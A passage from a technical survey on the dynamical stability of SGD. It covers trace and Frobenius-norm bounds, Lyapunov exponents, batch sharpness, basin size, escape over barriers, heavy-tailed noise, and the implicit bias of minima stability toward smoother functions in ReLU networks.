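By the exact result, a factor above 1 makes the minimum unstable. For squared error and one output, each $H_i$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue at an interpolating minimum, so $\operatorname{tr}(H_i^2)=(\operatorname{tr}H_i)^2$. The average of these squares is at least $(\operatorname{tr}H)^2$. Stability therefore requires

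$$\operatorname{tr}H\le\frac2\eta$$

Wu and Su (2023) proved this bound for single-example SGD in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. It is much stronger than the gradient-descent limit on sharpness. Summing Ma and Ying's bound over all $p$ parameters gives $2p/\eta$, which is too loose to be useful for large networks. For one of Wu and Su's networks, which had 10,100 parameters, Wu and Su's bound would be 20 at a step size of 0.1, while the summed bound would be 202,000. For larger batches, the argument above gives a limit of about $2B/\eta$, so the constraint weakens roughly in proportion to batch size.

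In *The alignment property of SGD noise*, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) limit the Frobenius norm instead. Their argument concerns the loss and the noise in the gradient. Let $K$ be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise for a single example. Near a minimum, they measure how strongly the noise concentrates in steep directions by the alignment factor

$$\mu=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KH)}{2L\,\|H\|_F^2}$$

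The noise alone raises the average loss after one step to at least

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2B}\operatorname{tr}(KH)=\frac{\eta^2\mu\,\|H\|_F^2}{B}\,L$$

If $\mu$ never falls below some $\mu_0$, the loss can stay bounded only when

$$\|H\|_F\le\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac B{\mu_0}}$$

Above this limit, SGD escapes the minimum exponentially fast. With $\mu_0=1$, $B=4$ and $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 20. At a minimum whose Hessian has Frobenius norm 40, the average loss would at least quadruple at every step and could rise from one millionth to 1 in about ten steps. When Wu, Wang and Su switched from gradient descent to SGD near sharp minima of several kinds of model, SGD reached a region of high loss in about ten steps.

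The exponential growth requires noise that increases with the loss, so that each rise makes the next one larger. If the noise had a fixed maximum size, the average loss at a minimum that is stable under gradient descent could grow only linearly.

Suppose a minimum has 100 eigenvalues of 0.5 and the rest zero, and the step size is 0.1. Its sharpness is 0.5, far below the limit of 20. Its Frobenius norm is 5, within the limit of 10 for $B=1$ and $\mu_0=1$. Its trace is 50, which exceeds 20, so single-example SGD is unstable there in mean square. The minimum satisfies the Frobenius bound despite this instability because the bound's derivation drops the contribution of the full gradient.

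The loss-based argument has the advantage of also working away from a minimum. Wu and Su suggest that it suits practical training, where SGD with large steps may move around a low-loss region for a long time without converging. In their simple models, which did converge, the trace stayed close to $2/\eta$ and the Frobenius bound was much looser.

### Which minima SGD can reach

Mean-square instability does not prove that SGD cannot converge, as the runs at $\eta=0.556$ illustrate. Chemnitz and Engel settle which minima are possible endpoints by using a Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of the logarithm of the distance. With $A_t=I-\eta H_{i_t}$ for the example drawn at step $t$, it is

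$$\Lambda=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\log\|A_T\cdots A_2A_1\|$$

where the norm covers only directions at right angles to the surface of minima. In the two-example model, $\Lambda=\tfrac12\log\big(|1-0.2\eta|\,|1-3.8\eta|\big)$, which becomes positive at 0.559.

SGD can converge arbitrarily close to the minimum if $\Lambda$ is negative but not if it is positive, so the sign of $\Lambda$ serves the same purpose as the comparison with $2/\eta$ in their gradient-descent theorem. The result covers regression with one output and a batch size of 1, under the same assumptions and two further conditions that almost every set of gradients satisfies. No example's squared gradient norm may equal $1/\eta$ or $2/\eta$, and the examples must not split into two groups whose gradients are mutually orthogonal.

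A positive probability can still be extremely small. In the two-example model, almost-sure stability returns for step sizes between about 4.70 and 5.26, far above the gradient-descent limit of 1. At $\eta=4.9$, drawing the shallow example multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.02, and drawing the steep one multiplies it by 17.6. One draw of each leaves the run closer to the minimum, so the linearised process converges. But on a real loss surface, a few steep draws in a row would carry the run out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

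Mulayoff and Michaeli note that other researchers ran extensive experiments and found no convergence far beyond the gradient-descent limit. The mean-square limits may therefore be better guides to practice, though they do not determine which minima SGD can reach in principle.

| Source | Condition | What it establishes | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Ma and E | eigenvalue condition on $H$ and $\Sigma$ | sufficient for mean-square stability; exact with one parameter | quadratic approximation |
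| Ma and Ying | the average map does not enlarge $k$-th moments | exact for each $k$, but hard to compute | squared error |
| Wu, Wang and Su | Frobenius norm at most $\sqrt{B/\mu_0}/\eta$ | necessary | squared error; alignment at least $\mu_0$ |
| Wu and Su | trace at most $2/\eta$ | necessary | squared error; batch size 1 |
| Mulayoff and Michaeli | generalised sharpness at most $2/\eta$ | exact for mean-square stability | no example's Hessian has a negative eigenvalue |
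| Chemnitz and Engel | sign of the Lyapunov exponent | determines possible endpoints, except when it is zero | one output; batch size 1 |

### Does the noise follow the curvature?

The Frobenius bound depends on the alignment factor staying above $\mu_0$. With one parameter, the factor simplifies to $\mu=s^2/a^2$, the squared ratio of non-uniformity to average curvature. It is 0.81 at $x=1$ and zero at $x=0$, where the examples have the same curvature and there is no noise to drive SGD away. Assuming that $\mu$ stays above $\mu_0$ therefore requires the examples' curvatures to differ by at least a fixed proportion of the average, so the bound needs no separate condition on non-uniformity.

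Wu, Wang and Su proved that $\mu\ge1$ for linear networks with unlimited Gaussian data. They also proved a positive lower bound on $\mu$ for models with random, fixed ReLU features and enough data, though the bound falls as the number of inputs grows. For ordinary nonlinear networks, they measured $\mu$ instead. In a small convolutional network, it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters increased more than a hundredfold. For VGG-19 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it was clearly positive throughout training.

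Theories of SGD often make the stronger assumption that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that this assumption generally fails. For cross-entropy, the usual justification requires the network to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which no network with finite weights does.

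They find that the covariance instead follows the average of the squared per-example Hessians, $\frac1N\sum_iH_i^2$. This is plausible near an interpolating minimum, where the gradient on example $i$ at displacement $\delta$ is about $H_i\delta$, so the noise covariance is approximately the average of $H_i\delta\delta^\top H_i$. If displacements are spread evenly over all directions, this average is proportional to the average of $H_i^2$. Zhang, Yang and Tu avoid assuming interpolation by comparing similar examples in two batches. They treat replacing one example with the other as a small change in the weights, which lets them express the difference in gradients in terms of the Hessian.

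Within individual fully connected layers, they fitted a power law between the noise variance along a Hessian eigenvector and the curvature in that direction:

$$K_{jj}\propto H_{jj}^{\gamma},\qquad 1\le\gamma\le2$$

They proved these bounds on the exponent for any layer where such a power law holds. The fitted exponent was close to 1 for squared error and above 1 for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance.

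The difference comes from which examples contribute to the steep directions. Each example's Hessian has one dominant eigenvalue. Under squared error, the size of this eigenvalue is nearly independent of its eigenvector's direction, so squaring the Hessians scales the contributions to all directions by about the same factor. Under cross-entropy, the largest eigenvalues tend to have eigenvectors along the steepest directions of the average Hessian, so squaring gives those directions extra weight.

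This finding is consistent with the Frobenius bound, which requires only a minimum amount of alignment and applies to squared error, where the relation is nearly linear. But it casts doubt on models that use a noise covariance proportional to $H$ for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. The evidence for the power law comes from fully connected layers late in training, so the law may not describe the whole network or early training.

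### The edge of stochastic stability

Under gradient descent, progressive sharpening raises the sharpness until it reaches $2/\eta$. Under SGD it levels off lower, and smaller batches make the plateau lower still. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity settles at $2/\eta$. They call it batch sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb E\left[\nabla L_{\mathcal B}^\top H_{\mathcal B}\,\nabla L_{\mathcal B}\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\|\nabla L_{\mathcal B}\|^2\right]}$$

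Here $L_{\mathcal B}$ is the loss on a random batch $\mathcal B$. The ratio measures the curvature of this loss along the SGD step for that batch. When the batch is the full dataset, the ratio is the curvature of the full loss along its gradient.

They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered around $2/\eta$ for a range of step sizes and batch sizes. Once batch sharpness levelled off, the sharpness of the full loss stopped rising too. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

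A plateau at $2/\eta$ does not by itself show that curvature limits the run. For example, suppose there is one parameter and each example has loss $\tfrac12(x-c_i)^2$, so the losses all have curvature 1 but different minima. SGD never settles, because each step moves $x$ towards the minimum of a different example, but the oscillations stay bounded until $\eta$ exceeds 2. Andreyev and Beneventano show that another ratio, which uses the full-data Hessian and gradient, is close to $2/\eta$ during any steady oscillation, including this one, which is caused by the differing minima.

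They therefore changed the step size or batch size during training. Once batch sharpness had reached $2/\eta$, raising the step size or reducing the batch size made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled at the threshold for the current step size. The same changes made earlier in training caused no spike. Lowering the step size or enlarging the batch started a new period of progressive sharpening. Full-loss sharpness cannot explain the spikes, because it was below both the old and the new value of $2/\eta$.

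Differences between batches affect stability through more than gradient noise. Adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent did not lower the sharpness plateau below $2/\eta$, even when the noise had the same covariance as SGD's gradient noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples did lower it below $2/\eta$, because reweighting changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient.

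The theory is less complete than the experiments. Andreyev and Beneventano's theorem states that, for some universal constant $c$, the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially when batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta+c\eta$. The two-example model shows that $c$ cannot be universal. With curvatures of 20 and 380 and a step size of 0.0054, batch sharpness is 379, about 8.6 above $2/\eta$, yet the average squared gradient shrinks by 5% per step. The margin must therefore depend on the curvatures, and batch sharpness is only an approximate indicator of instability. In the original model, with curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8, batch sharpness crosses $2/\eta$ at a step size of 0.528, below the mean-square limit of 0.552.

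Batch sharpness also does not determine the final value of the ordinary sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law relating batch size to how far the sharpness ends below $2/\eta$. The final sharpness also depended on the history of the run, since reducing the step size partway through training led to a lower value than using the smaller step size from the start. Chemnitz and Engel suggest tracking the Lyapunov exponent during training instead, but computing it for products of very large random matrices is difficult, and they leave that experiment to others.

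Andreyev and Beneventano did not analyse SGD with momentum, and their experiments cover only image classification. Mulayoff and Michaeli describe a 2023 analysis of SGD with momentum by Velikanov and colleagues, which assumes a momentum parameter close to 1 and gives the stability limit only implicitly. They also cite 2022 experiments by Gilmer and colleagues, in which SGD with momentum was stable only when training stayed mostly in regions with sharpness below roughly $2/\eta$.

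## How stability and basin size depend on each other

Stability depends on the curvature at a minimum, and basin size depends on how far the surrounding region extends, so neither implies the other. Suppose a loss on the interval from 0 to 4 has two wells, separated by a peak at 3. With small steps, gradient descent reaches the minimum of the wide well from every starting point between 0 and 3, and the minimum of the narrow well from every point between 3 and 4. A uniformly random start therefore leads to the wide well 75% of the time. If both minima have curvature 1, both are stable at every step size below 2, so stability cannot explain why gradient descent reaches the wide well more often.

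If we raise the curvature at the bottom of the wide well to 5, keep its edges where they are, and train with $\eta=0.5$, the curvature there exceeds the stability limit of 4. Each step multiplies a small displacement from the wide well's minimum by $1-2.5=-1.5$, so almost no run can settle there. At the narrow well's minimum the factor is 0.5, and runs converge.

A run can still stay inside a well whose minimum is unstable. Let $\theta$ be the displacement from the wide well's minimum, and suppose the loss within 1 of the minimum is $5\ln\cosh\theta$, which curves sharply at the minimum and becomes straighter farther away. A run that starts near the minimum moves away from it and never converges, but it stays in the well, eventually alternating between about −0.89 and 0.89.

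### Unstable minima have basins of zero volume

Stability and basin size are linked once the step size $\eta$ is fixed. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls an isolated minimum Milnor stable if its basin, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to it, has positive volume. The paper proves that, under a mild condition on the update, a minimum with positive curvature in every direction is Milnor stable if its sharpness is below $2/\eta$ and is not if its sharpness is above $2/\eta$.

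The proof for the unstable case works backwards from the minimum. A run that converges must eventually stay within any given neighbourhood of the minimum. Displacements grow along the steep direction, so the points from which a run stays in the neighbourhood and converges form a set of zero volume. Every other starting point that leads to the minimum reaches this set after some number of steps. If a step can never map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, the points that reach the set after any given number of steps also have zero volume, and so does the basin, which is the union of all these points.

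A step that can squash a region in this way is called singular. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, give an example with one parameter. The loss is $\tfrac12\theta^4-3\theta^2+8$ between −2 and 2, and $\theta^2$ elsewhere. With $\eta=0.5$, every point with $|\theta|>2$ lands on 0 in one step. The run stops there because 0 is a local maximum, where the gradient is zero. An unstable point therefore attracts a region of infinite length. With $\eta=0.25$, a step from the same region only halves $\theta$, so these points no longer all land on 0.

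Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved that almost every step size avoids this problem in networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers and common activations, including ReLU. The result covers both gradient descent and SGD. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) had already proved this for gradient descent on linear networks with squared error.

In an overparameterised network, even a stable minimum usually has a basin of zero volume, so it is more useful to consider groups of minima than single ones. Chemnitz and Engel's theorem shows that, under its assumptions, each minimum with sharpness above $2/\eta$ has a neighbourhood in which a run has zero probability of converging. Countably many of these neighbourhoods cover the set of all such minima, so the probability that a run converges anywhere in this set is also zero.

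Changing the optimiser can change which groups have positive probability. For a ReLU network with two weights, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar used Chemnitz and Engel's criteria to calculate which minima are stable under gradient descent and which are stable under SGD. At a step size of 0.15, the minima stable under SGD were a subset of those stable under gradient descent. At 0.3, with a different mix of training examples, the two sets did not overlap.

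### Basins at large step sizes

For the product model, with loss $\tfrac12(a\cdot b-k)^2$ and vectors $a$ and $b$, Liang and Montúfar found the region of convergence exactly. Let $S=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2$ at the starting point. If $\eta|k|<1$, gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost every starting point with

$$S+\sqrt{S^2-16k\,(a\cdot b-k)}<\frac8\eta$$

and from almost none where the left side is larger than $8/\eta$.

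At any minimum, $a\cdot b=k$ and $S$ equals the sharpness, so the condition becomes $S<4/\eta$. So although minima with sharpness between $2/\eta$ and $4/\eta$ are unstable, almost every run that starts next to one converges to a stable minimum elsewhere. The earlier run that left $(5,\,0.8)$ is an example, since the sharpness there is 25.64, between the thresholds of 20 and 40. Almost every run that starts next to a minimum with sharpness above $4/\eta$ fails to converge.

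Near the boundary of this region, the final sharpness is unpredictable. For $k=4$ and $\eta=0.1$, the lowest possible sharpness is 8 and the stability limit is 20. Given any interval between these values, every neighbourhood of a boundary point contains a set of starting points with positive volume that lead to minima with sharpness in that interval. Stability still limits the final sharpness, but a slight change in the starting point can move it anywhere within the allowed range.

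In this model the boundary is smooth, but it becomes fractal when the loss includes a penalty $\tfrac r2(\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2)$ on large weights. With single weights $a$ and $b$ and $k>r$, the penalised loss has two minima, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. With infinitely small steps, the line $a+b=0$ separates their basins. A finite step multiplies $a+b$ by $1-\eta(ab-k+r)$, so a run crosses the line whenever $ab-k+r$ exceeds $1/\eta$. The minimum it reaches then depends on how many times it crosses.

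Liang and Montúfar proved that repeated folding of this kind makes the boundary between convergence and divergence self-similar, and they estimated its dimension at 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. For a boundary of this dimension in the plane, the share of starting points with an uncertain outcome shrinks roughly as the measurement error to the power $2-1.249=0.751$. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely therefore cuts that share by a factor of about 5.6, compared with 10 for a smooth boundary.

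A three-layer ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. At moderate step sizes, the final sharpness was close to $2/\eta$. At larger step sizes, small changes in step size moved the final sharpness across almost the whole range below $2/\eta$. With weight decay, a two-dimensional map of starting points showed fractal patterns in both the final loss and the final sharpness.

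### Does greater stability mean a larger basin?

Badger (2022) argues in *Why Deep Learning Generalizes* that a small increase in a minimum's stability greatly enlarges its basin. He uses "stability" to mean how far one can move the parameters in any direction before the output changes by more than a set amount. This measures the low-loss basin's width and does not involve a step size.

His example compares two wells with flat bottoms 2 and 4 units wide. The slopes add 2 units to each, so the full basins are 4 and 6 units wide. In 1,000 dimensions, the smaller basin's volume is $(2/3)^{1000}$, or about $10^{-176}$, times that of the larger, so a random start would almost never fall in the smaller one.

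The conclusion depends on giving both wells equally wide slopes. If the slopes add 4 units to the narrower bottom and 0.5 to the wider one, the basins are 6 and 4.5 wide, and the more "stable" minimum has a basin about $10^{125}$ times smaller. Badger also cites the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of a set after it is expanded in every direction. The inequality supports the claim that widening a given basin makes it much larger, but not the claim that the minimum with the wider bottom has the larger basin.

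Among quadratic wells of equal depth, flatter wells are wider and stable at larger step sizes. This link between width and stability doesn't hold for wells in general, because two wells can have the same curvature at their minima, and therefore the same largest stable step size for gradient descent, but different widths.

Badger studied how hard it is to reach bad solutions by training a convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images while rewarding high loss on the test images. Training accuracy exceeded 90% and test accuracy fell to 2.4%, compared with a test accuracy of about 60% for ordinary training at a similar training accuracy. Reaching the bad solution took many more epochs. This is consistent with bad solutions having small basins, but the extra epochs may also be due to the harder objective, and he did not measure the basins.

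### Escape over a barrier

Noise can carry a run out of a well even when the minimum is stable. The barrier height $\Delta L$ is the difference between the loss at the minimum and the loss at the lowest pass out of the well, which is a saddle point. If the noise is Gaussian, weak and equally strong in every direction, a classical formula gives the mean escape time:

$$\tau=\frac{2\pi}{|\lambda_b|}\sqrt{\frac{|\det H_b|}{\det H_a}}\;e^{\Delta L/D}$$

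Here $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians at the minimum and the saddle, $\lambda_b$ is the saddle's negative eigenvalue, and $D$ is the noise strength. The factor $(\det H_a)^{-1/2}$ is proportional to the volume of a quadratic bowl. So if two wells share the same saddle and have equal depth, the run stays in each for a time proportional to its local volume.

SGD noise is not equally strong in every direction. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, took its covariance to be $H/B$ near a minimum and derived

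$$\tau=\frac{2\pi}{|\lambda_b|}\exp\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{\lambda_a}+\frac{1-s}{|\lambda_b|}\right)\right]$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the minimum's curvature along the escape path and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Curvature now appears in the exponent. Take $B=10$, $\eta=0.1$, $\Delta L=0.05$, $s=0.5$ and $|\lambda_b|=1$. Raising $\lambda_a$ from 1 to 10 lowers the exponent from 10 to 5.5, so the run escapes about 90 times sooner. With equal noise in all directions, the same change would shorten the escape time only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. Doubling the batch size, halving the step size or doubling the barrier height each doubles the exponent.

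Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a standard test function and on small networks trained on four tabular datasets, with 100 simulated escapes per setting. The logarithm of the escape time varied with sharpness, batch size and step size as predicted. They varied the sharpness by replacing the loss $f(\theta)$ with $f(\sqrt k\,\theta)$, which multiplies every curvature by $k$. This also divides the width of the well by $\sqrt k$ and leaves the barrier height unchanged, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of width.

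If noise lets a run move between wells indefinitely, the starting point stops mattering, and the share of time the run spends in each well is proportional to that well's mean escape time. Real training may be too short for this to apply. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that a barrier that is high relative to the noise can trap SGD for extremely long times.

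The formula by Xie and colleagues cannot describe an interpolating minimum under squared error, where the gradient noise vanishes. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, instead took the noise covariance to be $2LH/B$, so that it shrinks with the loss. The escape rate is then proportional to

$$\left[\frac{L_{\text{saddle}}}{L_{\text{min}}}\right]^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h}+1-\frac n2\right)}$$

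where $h$ is the curvature along the escape path and $n$ is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. What matters is the ratio of the two losses, not their difference. For example, let the exponent be −6 and the barrier height 0.01. Lowering the loss at the minimum from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the ratio from 11 to 101 and makes escape about 600,000 times slower.

This formula also connects escape with stability. The barrier stops holding the run when $n$ exceeds $2(B/(\eta h)+1)$. If all $n$ large eigenvalues equal $h$, the trace is $nh$, and the minimum can hold the run only if

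$$nh<\frac{2B}{\eta}+2h$$

For large $n$, this limit on the trace is nearly the same as the limit of about $2B/\eta$ from mean-square stability. With $B=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $h=0.5$, the first limit is 21 and the second is 20.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Under Gaussian noise of constant strength, the time SGD takes to leave a basin grows exponentially with the height of the barrier but only as a power of the basin's width. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this contradicts the idea that SGD prefers wide minima, because SGD would stay longer in a slightly deeper basin than in a much wider one. Height affects the exit time more than width does because Gaussian noise moves the parameters along a continuous path, so they have to climb the barrier to leave.

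Heavy-tailed noise occasionally produces very large steps, because the probability of a step larger than $z$ falls only as $z^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index. One such step can clear the barrier, so escape depends on the distance to the basin's edge. *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2019) cites earlier results that the exit time then depends on the basin's width and on $\alpha$, but not on the barrier's height.

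Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, show that clipping, which caps the length of each update, strengthens the preference for wide basins. If leaving a basin takes at least $J$ updates of the maximum length, the exit time is roughly

$$\eta^{-\left[J(\alpha-1)+1\right]}$$

With $\alpha=1.5$ and $\eta=0.001$, and ignoring constant factors, leaving a basin takes about 32,000 steps for $J=1$ and a million for $J=2$. A run that moves between two such basins therefore spends about 97% of its time in the wider one, and this share approaches 100% as the step size shrinks. In a simulation with four minima, clipped heavy-tailed SGD spent almost all its time in the two wider wells. SGD kept visiting all four wells when the heavy-tailed noise was not clipped, and it stayed trapped when the noise was light-tailed.

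Researchers disagree about whether ordinary SGD noise is heavy-tailed. Xie and colleagues argue that the evidence for heavy tails came from pooling gradient values across parameters, whose noise levels differ. When they compared the noise across batches instead, it looked approximately Gaussian for batch sizes above 16. Wang and Rhee's training method does not depend on the answer, because it adds heavy-tailed noise before clipping. In their experiments, the method found flatter solutions with better test performance than standard SGD did.

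### Does SGD seek flatness or sharpness?

Barriers may matter less in overparameterised networks, where a run can drift along a connected valley of minima. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) models such a valley by $L=\tfrac12\lambda(x)y^2$, where $x$ is the position along the valley and $y$ the distance from its floor. If the noise variance across the valley is $\kappa$ times the variance along it, the model's stationary distribution implies that the time a run spends at $x$ is proportional to $\lambda(x)^{-\kappa/2}$.

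With equal noise in both directions, $\kappa=1$, and the time spent in each stretch of the valley is proportional to its width. A stretch with a quarter of the curvature of another gets twice the time when $\kappa=1$ and 1,024 times as much when $\kappa=10$. SGD noise of this kind therefore greatly strengthens the preference for volume. However, too much noise raises the average curvature along the run above $2/\eta$, and the run diverges.

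This preference depends on the noise being strongest in the steepest directions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, analysed a case where it need not be, a deep linear network trained on labels with random errors that it cannot fit. For small step sizes, SGD approximately minimises

$$L+\frac\eta4\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla L_{\mathcal B}\|^2$$

where $L_{\mathcal B}$ is the loss on a random batch. Among the global minima, it therefore selects those where the batch gradients are smallest on average. In this model they all have the same sharpness, here measured by the trace, wherever training started.

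The selected minimum is the flattest one only if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs. Take two layers, two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, and the identity as the true map. If the label noise has standard deviation 1 on one output and $\sigma$ on the other, the trace is

$$\sqrt2\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\left(1+\frac1\sigma\right)+\frac{2\sqrt2\,(1+\sigma)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

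This equals 8, the lowest possible value, at $\sigma=1$. It rises to 18.7 at $\sigma=10$ and 145.7 at $\sigma=100$. SGD reduces the gradient noise by making the last-layer weights for the noisier output relatively small and compensating with larger first-layer weights. The function stays the same, but the Hessian changes, as it does when one rescales ReLU layers.

Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers, when the label noise was more uneven. In the linear model, switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening. They suggest that language models may sharpen partly because of uneven label noise, since common function words are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

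The model shows that SGD can be more likely to settle in a sharper minimum even when flatter ones are available and stable. It does not cover large step sizes or the edge of stability, and it does not distinguish among interpolating minima, where the gradient is zero on every batch.

The table compares the four measures for a fixed loss function.

| Measure | Depends on the optimiser? | Depends on the step size? | Effect of rescaling the solution | Reach |
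|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | no | no | changes | local: second derivatives at the solution |
| Local volume | no | no | usually changes | intermediate: as far as straight lines from the solution stay below the cutoff |
| Effective basin size | yes | yes | none for all settings that compute a function; can change for one neighbourhood | global: every possible starting point |
| Dynamical stability | yes | yes | can turn a stable minimum unstable, or the reverse | local: the optimiser's updates near the solution |

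## What stability implies about the learned function

Stability depends on a network's parameters, whereas generalisation depends only on the function the network computes. In networks with one hidden layer, a limit on sharpness is also a limit on the function. As noted earlier, with half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian at an interpolating minimum is

$$H=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

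where $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the gradient of the network's output on training input $x_i$ with respect to the parameters. In a shallow network, these gradients contain the weights themselves. A function that needs large weights can therefore have high curvature at every parameter setting that computes it, and a large step size then rules it out.

### From curvature to bends

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked this out for a ReLU network with a single input:

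$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_jx+b_j)+c$$

The graph of such a function consists of straight segments. Hidden unit $j$ switches on or off at $\tau_j=-b_j/w_j$, where it bends the graph by changing the slope by $|v_jw_j|$. At inputs where the unit is active, the derivatives of the output are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}=v_jx,\qquad\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}=v_j,\qquad\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_j}=w_jx+b_j$$

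They are zero where the unit is inactive, and $\partial f/\partial c$ is always 1.

The sharpness is at least the squared length of the average of the $N$ gradients. The parameter $c$ contributes 1 to this squared length. If unit $j$ is active on a fraction $P_j$ of the training inputs, and these have mean $m_j$, the unit contributes

$$P_j^2\left[v_j^2(1+m_j^2)+w_j^2(m_j-\tau_j)^2\right]\;\ge\;2\,|v_jw_j|\,P_j^2\,|m_j-\tau_j|\sqrt{1+m_j^2}$$

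because $s^2+t^2\ge2st$ for any two numbers. The right-hand side contains the weights only through the product $v_jw_j$, which rescaling does not change. The bound therefore holds for every parameter setting that computes $f$, including the flattest one.

A unit can be active on either side of its bend. Let $g(\tau)$ be the smaller of the two values of $P^2|m-\tau|\sqrt{1+m^2}$, where $P$ is the fraction of training inputs on one side of $\tau$ and $m$ is their mean. Adding up the contributions gives

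$$\text{sharpness}\ge1+2\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx$$

For a function made of straight segments, the integral is the sum over all bends of the change in slope times the weight $g$ at the bend. Since a stable minimum has sharpness of at most $2/\eta$,

$$\int|f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\le\frac1\eta-\frac12$$

The theorem assumes that the network fits the data exactly under squared error and that no bend lies exactly on a training input. It also covers SGD, whose average displacement near a minimum follows the gradient-descent update. The bound does not include the number of hidden units or the initialisation. It tightens as the step size grows, allowing only fewer or gentler bends. At $\eta=2$ the bound is zero, so the function must be a straight line across the data.

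### The weight near the edge of the data

The weight $g$ is largest near the centre of the training inputs and falls to zero at the edge. The table shows this effect for 100 inputs evenly spaced from −0.99 to 0.99. The last three columns give the largest change in slope that the theorem allows for a function with only one bend.

| Position of the bend | Weight $g$ | $\eta=0.1$ | $\eta=0.5$ | $\eta=1$ |
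|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 | 77 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,100 | 8,700 | 2,900 |

Suppose the correct output is 0 everywhere. The constant function 0 fits the data, but so does a function with a spike of height 1 and width 0.01 between two neighbouring training inputs. The spike has three bends, which change the slope by 200, 400 and 200. If the spike is centred at 0, the weighted integral is about 111, so the spiked solution is unstable at every step size above 0.009.

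The same spike centred at 0.9 has a weighted integral of only 0.14. The theorem gives only a necessary condition for stability, but a direct calculation shows that this spike can be stable. If its three units are active to the right of their bends and have suitably scaled weights, the trace of the Hessian is about 7.3, and gradient descent can stay at this solution with any step size up to 0.27. The integral's weight is zero beyond the outermost training inputs, so stability does not restrict bends there.

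The weight also depends on where the inputs lie relative to zero. Adding 10 to every input makes the weight at the centre about 8.5 times larger, because of the factor $\sqrt{1+m^2}$. Shifting a stable function sideways along with its inputs can therefore make it unstable.

Mulayoff and colleagues tested the theorem by training a network with 80 hidden units to fit 10 random points. They used 200 step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5, with the same initial weights each time. The functions became smoother as the step size grew, especially near the centre. One function found with a large step was flat in the middle but bent strongly outside the range of the data. For each function, the theoretical lower bound on sharpness was close to the sharpness of the flattest parameter setting. In a separate test, they tripled the step size as a run approached a minimum; the loss jumped, and the run ended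 at a smoother function.

The step size does not always affect which minimum training reaches. When Mulayoff and colleagues started from smaller weights, all step sizes below some threshold led to the same minimum, which was flat enough to be stable at each of them. At very large step sizes, the bends tend to fall exactly on training inputs, where the theorem does not apply. A second theorem covers this case for bounded weights and a stricter form of stability. Its bound has an extra term, which is small when the number of hidden units beyond what the function needs is small relative to $N$.

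### Many inputs and the value of depth

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the bound to $d$ inputs. Each hidden unit now switches on across a flat boundary $u_j\cdot x=t_j$, where $u_j$ is a vector of length 1. Let $a_j$ be the unit's outgoing weight times the length of its vector of incoming weights. At a stable interpolating minimum,

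$$\sum_j|a_j|\,g(u_j,t_j)\le\frac1\eta-\frac12$$

Here $g(u,t)$ is the smaller of the two values that $P^2\,|u\cdot m-t|\sqrt{1+\|m\|^2}$ takes on the two sides of the boundary. As before, this assumes one hidden layer, squared error, an exact fit, and no training input on a boundary. When no two units share a boundary, the sum is also a weighted integral of the function's Laplacian, which adds up its second derivatives along each input coordinate.

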